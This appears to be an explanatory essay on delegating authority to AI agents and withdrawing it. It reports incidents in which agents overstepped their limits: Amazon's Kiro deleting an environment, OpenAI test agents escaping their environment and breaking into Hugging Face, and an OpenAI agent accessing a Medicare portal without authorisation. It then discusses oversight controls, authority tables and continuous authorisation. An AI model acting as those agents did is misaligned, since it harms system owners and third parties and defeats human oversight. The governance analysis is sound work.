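In December 2025, an interruption hit Cost Explorer, the tool Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing Amazon employees, that it lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to the newspaper, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

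Amazon confirmed the interruption but disputed the cause. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured access role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It added that the interruption affected one service in one region and that no customer had asked about it.

Amazon had set all the limits and owned Kiro, the access roles and the service that failed. By default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to the Financial Times, the change did not require a second engineer's review. Amazon later made such reviews mandatory for access to live systems.

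The two accounts are compatible because the wrong role made the deletion possible and Kiro then chose to carry it out. Calling this "user error" blames the person closest to the agent, which is what Elish warned about, although Amazon fixed its own procedures. Amazon has answered for the decision mostly internally and to the press.

### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI set the limits for the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It chose the models, built the test environment and left off its usual safeguards. It was also best placed to check whether the agents stayed within those limits. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out of the environment, and that it learned of the attack days later,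 from Hugging Face.

California's complaint, filed on 16 November, rejects the idea of "rogue" AI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This responds directly to the responsibility gap. The state needs to show only that an escape of this kind was likely, not that anyone could have predicted which company the agents would attack. No court has ruled on these allegations.

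Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with a community's shared rights. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted one for each customer OpenAI misled, the sum could be much larger. None of this would compensate Hugging Face, where the agents reached five customer datasets.

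An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit singles out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs have had similar incidents. That is some reason for industry-wide rules, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI failed to monitor its own tests.

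The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has explained itself. OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and says it has worked constructively with the attorney general. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

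### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics and no patient records were involved, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

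OpenAI had again set the agent's limits, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes a company statement that said, "Our models took actions we did not intend." OpenAI could have noticed the breach from the agent's records, and Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, could have noticed it from the portal's. One question for the Australian inquiry was why the country's security agencies had failed to detect the breach.

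Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government gave to parliament:

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Services Australia's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
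- **15 September:** They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

It took nine days from the email for the news to reach the prime minister's office.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also found fault with the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. It recommends that agencies share information better and that the government consider requiring AI companies to report such incidents within a fixed time.

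The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive by phone, so the company has had to answer for the breach politically. Whether it broke the law is less clear. Australia's offence of unauthorised access generally requires that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that against a company whose agent did something nobody had asked for. This leaves a responsibility gap in one criminal offence, though not in every kind of responsibility. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

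The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The government plans a dedicated regulator that could impose significant penalties, and it has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop an AI model that engages in harmful conduct. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, but not that anyone there had intended it.

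## Deciding how much authority to delegate, and when to withdraw it

An organisation that has to show it took reasonable steps to prevent harm needs a reason for everything it lets an agent do alone. The hospital must therefore decide which actions the containment agent may take at night without waking anyone. Requiring the agent to ask first prevents some needless isolations, but it gives a real intruder more time.

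The agent should act without prior approval when the expected harm of a needless act is less than the expected harm of waiting:

(1 − *p*) × *N* < *p* × *W*

Here *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *N* is the harm from acting on a false alarm, and *W* is the harm a real attack does while the agent waits for an answer.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attack is real and waiting would cost $20,000. The expected harm of waiting is 0.9 × $20,000 = $18,000. The agent then compares this with the machine it wants to isolate:

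- **A staff laptop:** A needless isolation costs $100, so the expected harm is 0.1 × $100 = $10. This is far below $18,000, and the agent should act.
- **A clinical system:** A needless isolation costs $1,000,000, so the expected harm is 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. This is above $18,000, and the agent should ask.

The agent should act alone only if *p* is above *N* ÷ (*N* + *W*), which is about 0.5% for the laptop and 98% for the clinical system. This is the earlier threshold for acting on an alarm, with the harms measured in dollars.

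### What the rule assumes

The rule depends on a reasonably accurate *p*, though an error matters little for a staff laptop, where even at 50% the expected cost is $50 for acting and $10,000 for asking. An error matters more for a computer at the admissions desk, where a needless isolation might cost $50,000. There, the agent should act if *p* is 90% ($5,000 against $18,000) but ask if it is 50% ($25,000 against $10,000), and the threshold is about 71%.

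The cost of waiting depends on how quickly someone answers. If an attack does $1,000 of damage a minute, a 20-minute wait allows $20,000 of damage. If the manager took two hours to answer, the expected harm would rise to $108,000, and the rule would let the agent isolate the clinical system without asking. A hospital with poor night cover would therefore hand over its most dangerous decisions to the agent, when it would do better to put a second person on call. With a five-minute wait, the expected harm falls to $4,500, and the agent should ask before isolating even the admissions desk.

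The rule also assumes that the person who answers will reject needless requests. If the manager approves half of them, asking about the clinical system prevents $50,000 of expected harm instead of $100,000, which still justifies the wait. If she approves nine in ten, asking prevents only $10,000, and the hospital needs to fix the approval process before relying on it.

Applying the rule to one machine at a time can isolate too many machines in total. At a 1% chance of a real attack, the rule favors isolating a laptop, because the expected cost of isolating it needlessly is $99 and the expected loss from leaving it connected is $200. The hospital's detector raises about a thousand such alarms a day. Losing 200 laptops at once does far more harm than 200 times $100, because nurses can no longer borrow one from the next ward, so the hospital also needs a limit on the total number isolated.

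Finally, the rule puts every harm on one scale. Some hospitals will refuse to put a price on a patient's life, and they can require approval for any act that might endanger a patient. The $100 figure for a laptop also applies only if someone reconnects it in the morning, and *N* is much higher for an act that nobody can undo.

### An authority table for the containment agent

The hospital should do this arithmetic in advance. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide when an action needs human approval. If the agent estimated the harms itself, an attacker who could influence its estimates could widen its authority.

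With a 90% chance of a real attack and a $20,000 cost of waiting, the hospital compares each expected harm with $18,000:

| Action | Harm if needless | Expected harm | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a staff laptop | $100 | $10 | Act alone, up to 20 an hour |
| Lock a staff member's account for up to four hours | $2,000 | $200 | Act alone |
| Isolate the admissions desk computer | $50,000 | $5,000 | Act alone if *p* is at least 80%, and phone the desk |
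| Isolate a laptop that shows drug charts | $300,000 | $30,000 | Ask first |
| Isolate a clinical system | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | Ask first |
| Delete logs or change its own limits | – | – | Never |

The threshold for the admissions desk is 80% instead of 71% because the estimates are rough. The hospital should also set a minimum probability for laptops and accounts, well above 0.5%, so that weak alarms don't use up the hourly limit.

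Deleting logs is never urgent, so *W* is zero and the rule provides no reason for the agent to act alone. The hospital bans the agent from deleting logs because a person can do it during the day.

The original grant kept the agent away from servers altogether. An "ask first" rule is looser, because it lets the agent act on a server once a request is approved. The hospital should make this change only if the person on call can judge these requests.

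### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock markets had to limit fast automated programs long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market. The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, traced the failure to two mistakes:

1. In 2005 Knight moved some code in its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges. This broke an old function that Knight no longer meant to use but had left in place.
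2. In late July 2012 Knight deployed new code to the router incorrectly, and certain orders then triggered the old function. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case, adds that the new code missed one server and that no second technician checked the work.

The broken function did not detect when an order was complete, so the router kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over four million orders while processing 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute.

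Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the losses. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent them 97 automated emails that identified an error in the router, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, Knight kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault. At the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $50 million even if they had found the fault in five minutes.

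The market access rule, a US regulation, requires automatic limits for brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through them. Their systems must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous, before the orders reach the market. Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer who wants to trade faster cannot loosen them.

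Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those coming in. Such a control would have shown about 19,000 orders going out for each one coming in. Knight's capital limits could not stop orders, and the account that received the trades was not linked to the automatic controls on the firm's total exposure. In the SEC's first case under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* reports that the firm later added controls that shut down trading at set thresholds.

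The hospital can use the same design. Many of Knight's orders would have looked ordinary individually, so only a limit on the total could have caught the problem. The hospital's console counts isolations across all the sub-agents. The hospital, not the agent's supplier, should control the limit. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, found that some firms relied on vendors' controls without understanding them. Some let a trading venue set their limits, and a few did not know what those limits were.

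Stopping is safer for a broker than for a hospital, though. A broker that stops trading keeps whatever shares it holds, while a hospital's containment agent that stops at 20 laptops leaves an intruder active on the twenty-first. Reaching the limit should therefore trigger a call to the security manager, who can raise the limit for the night.

### The six agencies' advice

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK is more cautious than the delegation rule. The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to first consider whether they could simplify or drop the task instead. Until testing methods and standards mature, they say, organisations should put reversibility ahead of efficiency and assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

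Under the agencies' approach, an organisation classifies the stakes of each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Several agents have to agree on a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action also needs a person's approval.

They also recommend separating roles, for example into an "Orchestrator", a "Reader" and an "Actuator". At the hospital, the reader could examine alerts and emails but have no credential for the console. The orchestrator could decide what to do, and the actuator could isolate machines but never see an email. Like CaMeL's quarantined model, the reader might still pass on a false report.

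Grants should expire and leave a record, and no agent should be able to change its own privileges. The agencies would also increase an agent's independence in steps. The hospital might use these:

1. The agent recommends isolations, and analysts compare them with their own decisions.
2. The agent isolates a laptop after a person approves.
3. The agent isolates up to five laptops an hour on its own.
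4. The limit rises to 20.

Under the guidance, continuing evaluation determines when to expand or roll back an agent's autonomy. The agencies also want permissions to shrink automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly. For example, if the containment agent tried to delete logs three times in one night, the console could immediately return it to the second step.

The guidance barely covers the harm that delay can cause. A hospital that followed it strictly might keep its agent away from any machine with patient records, and an intruder who broke in at midnight could then work until morning. The authority table is closer to the Directorate's separate advice on cyber defence, in which the Directorate envisages AI responding at machine speed.

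### Other frameworks and laws

The six agencies' advice is voluntary, and so is Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework also asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and data in advance, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It is meant for organisations in general and gives more attention than the agencies' advice to users, who need to know what an agent can do and how to work with it responsibly.

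The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) expectations carry more force because they apply duties that financial firms already have. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they build an AI system or buy it. They must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. Knight would not have met the requirement on controls.

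The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank would have to work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), separate advice for consumers describes two ways to grant authority, either approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits. An agent that only presents information at first may need regulatory authorisation once its developer adds payments, so a company has to repeat its assessment as the product changes.

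US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would give people the right to have an agent act for them on large online platforms. He introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), requires the user's authorisation to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission, and the second agent would have the same duties as the first.

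The draft bill also requires real-time records of what the agent does, except for records the user has told it to delete. A user who deleted them could later find it hard to prove that the agent had overreached. The bill also does not settle how the user, the seller, the platform and the agent's provider should divide the losses from a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected.

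The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to record events automatically and to let people understand their limits, override their output and stop them. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Most of these requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

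The containment agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, because the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from one of the main high-risk categories. That could change if the hospital also used the agent's findings to evaluate or discipline staff, because monitoring employees' behaviour is a separate high-risk category. The FCA's expectations and the American bill would not cover the agent.

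### Assurance cases

None of these frameworks tells the hospital how much evidence it needs before it raises the limit from five laptops an hour to 20. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power organise this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions. The hospital's might begin like this:

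- **Claim:** Fewer than 1% of the agent's isolations of staff laptops hit a healthy machine.
- **Evidence:** An analyst examined 300 randomly chosen isolations and found no mistakes.
- **Assumptions:** The agent still runs the same model. The cases were independent. The analyst would have recognised a mistake. The laptops still run much the same software as they did during the review.

Anyone who doubts the claim can now raise a specific objection. A reviewer might point out that 60 of the 300 isolations came from one worm, or that the hospital installed a new remote-support tool last week.

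The claim is also deliberately narrow. Missed intruders need a separate claim with its own evidence. Clinical systems do too, because 300 good laptop isolations do not justify letting the agent disconnect a clinical system.

### Withdrawing authority when the evidence lapses

An assurance case can become outdated quickly while the agent's permissions stay the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes automatically reducing an agent's authority when the evidence for it no longer holds. Unlike revoking a token, this does not require anyone to notice a problem and decide to act.

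In Shajari's design, a piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it meets two conditions:

Valid(*e*, *t*) AND Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

*X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test report can be genuine and recent, and so valid, but no longer applicable because it concerns an earlier version of the agent. The system works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, then uses the organisation's policy to determine how much authority those claims justify. That authority cannot exceed the ceiling the principal has set.

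Shajari's main example is a trading agent that its developers tested in ordinary market conditions. During a severe disruption, the agent, its model and its credentials stay the same, but the tests no longer apply. The system could then lower the agent's trading limits, require approval for each trade, or restrict it to making recommendations.

Suppose the supplier replaces the model behind the hospital's agent at one in the morning. The review of 300 isolations covered the old model, so it no longer applies. With no evidence about the new model, the hospital's policy might be to treat a stated probability of 90% as 50%. The agent could still isolate staff laptops without asking, because $50 is far less than $10,000, but it would have to ask before isolating the admissions desk computer. It could regain its full authority once it had passed a new set of staged attacks and an analyst had reviewed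 enough of its isolations.

An action may also be waiting in a queue when the agent's authority changes. Shajari gives each version of the agent's authority an epoch number. If the system authorises an order under epoch 41 and the agent's trading limit then falls, the epoch becomes 42, and the enforcement point rejects the order until the system authorises it again.

Shajari tested the design in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software can reduce and restore authority as intended in one field, but not that doing so prevents harm in practice.

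The method also depends on someone listing the right assumptions. Nobody at CrowdStrike had written down that its tests relied on a wildcard in the 21st field, so no automatic system could have reacted when a rule arrived without that wildcard. An intruder could also exploit the withdrawals. If the agent loses authority whenever a network sensor goes offline, an intruder can disable a sensor before attacking. The hospital should therefore leave the agent some minimum authority that does not depend on evidence an intruder can remove, such as the three isolations that each sub-agent reserves for outages.

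Reducing authority should be easier than restoring it. The hospital could let anyone on the security team reduce the agent's authority but require two people to restore it. Reducing it by mistake usually means a night of extra phone calls, but a faulty agent that gets its authority back could disconnect a ward.

### Paperwork and checks

An organisation can write policies, registers and assurance cases without placing any limit on its agent. Knight reviewed its controls, but the SEC found that the review largely consisted of listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. A list of existing controls cannot show which ones are missing. The market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight sent its erroneous orders, and it did not stop any of them.

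Assurance cases can fail in the same way. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. They treated the work largely as documenting that assumption, and missed the danger.

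The American bill could encourage more of this. The draft from Sen. Mark Warner's office would let the regulator accept an agent provider's own statement that it complies, and would allow up to 180 days to evaluate the registration.

The objection is strong against any duty that a document can satisfy. It is weaker when the duty is to have a control that works, because someone can test the control. The hospital can pair each promise with a test that fails if the control is missing:

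| Promise | Test |
|---|---|
| The agent isolates at most 20 laptops an hour | Request the isolation of 21 spare laptops and see whether the console refuses the last |
| The agent loses authority when its model changes | Install a new version in a test copy and see whether it now has to ask about the admissions desk |
| The manager can stop the agent | Have her stop it without warning and time how long its requests keep working |
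| Someone answers at night | Send a test request at 3:00 and time the reply |

The last test also improves the authority table by replacing a guess about the length of the wait with a measurement. If people usually take 40 minutes to answer, *W* is $40,000 instead of $20,000, and the hospital has to recalculate every row.

Some documents are still necessary. Knight lacked adequate written procedures for a serious technical failure, and its staff kept the router running while they looked for the cause. A one-page instruction to disconnect it first could have saved much of the $460 million Knight lost. At the hospital, a note on why the limit is 20 gives the next security manager a reason not to raise it to 200 after a busy night.
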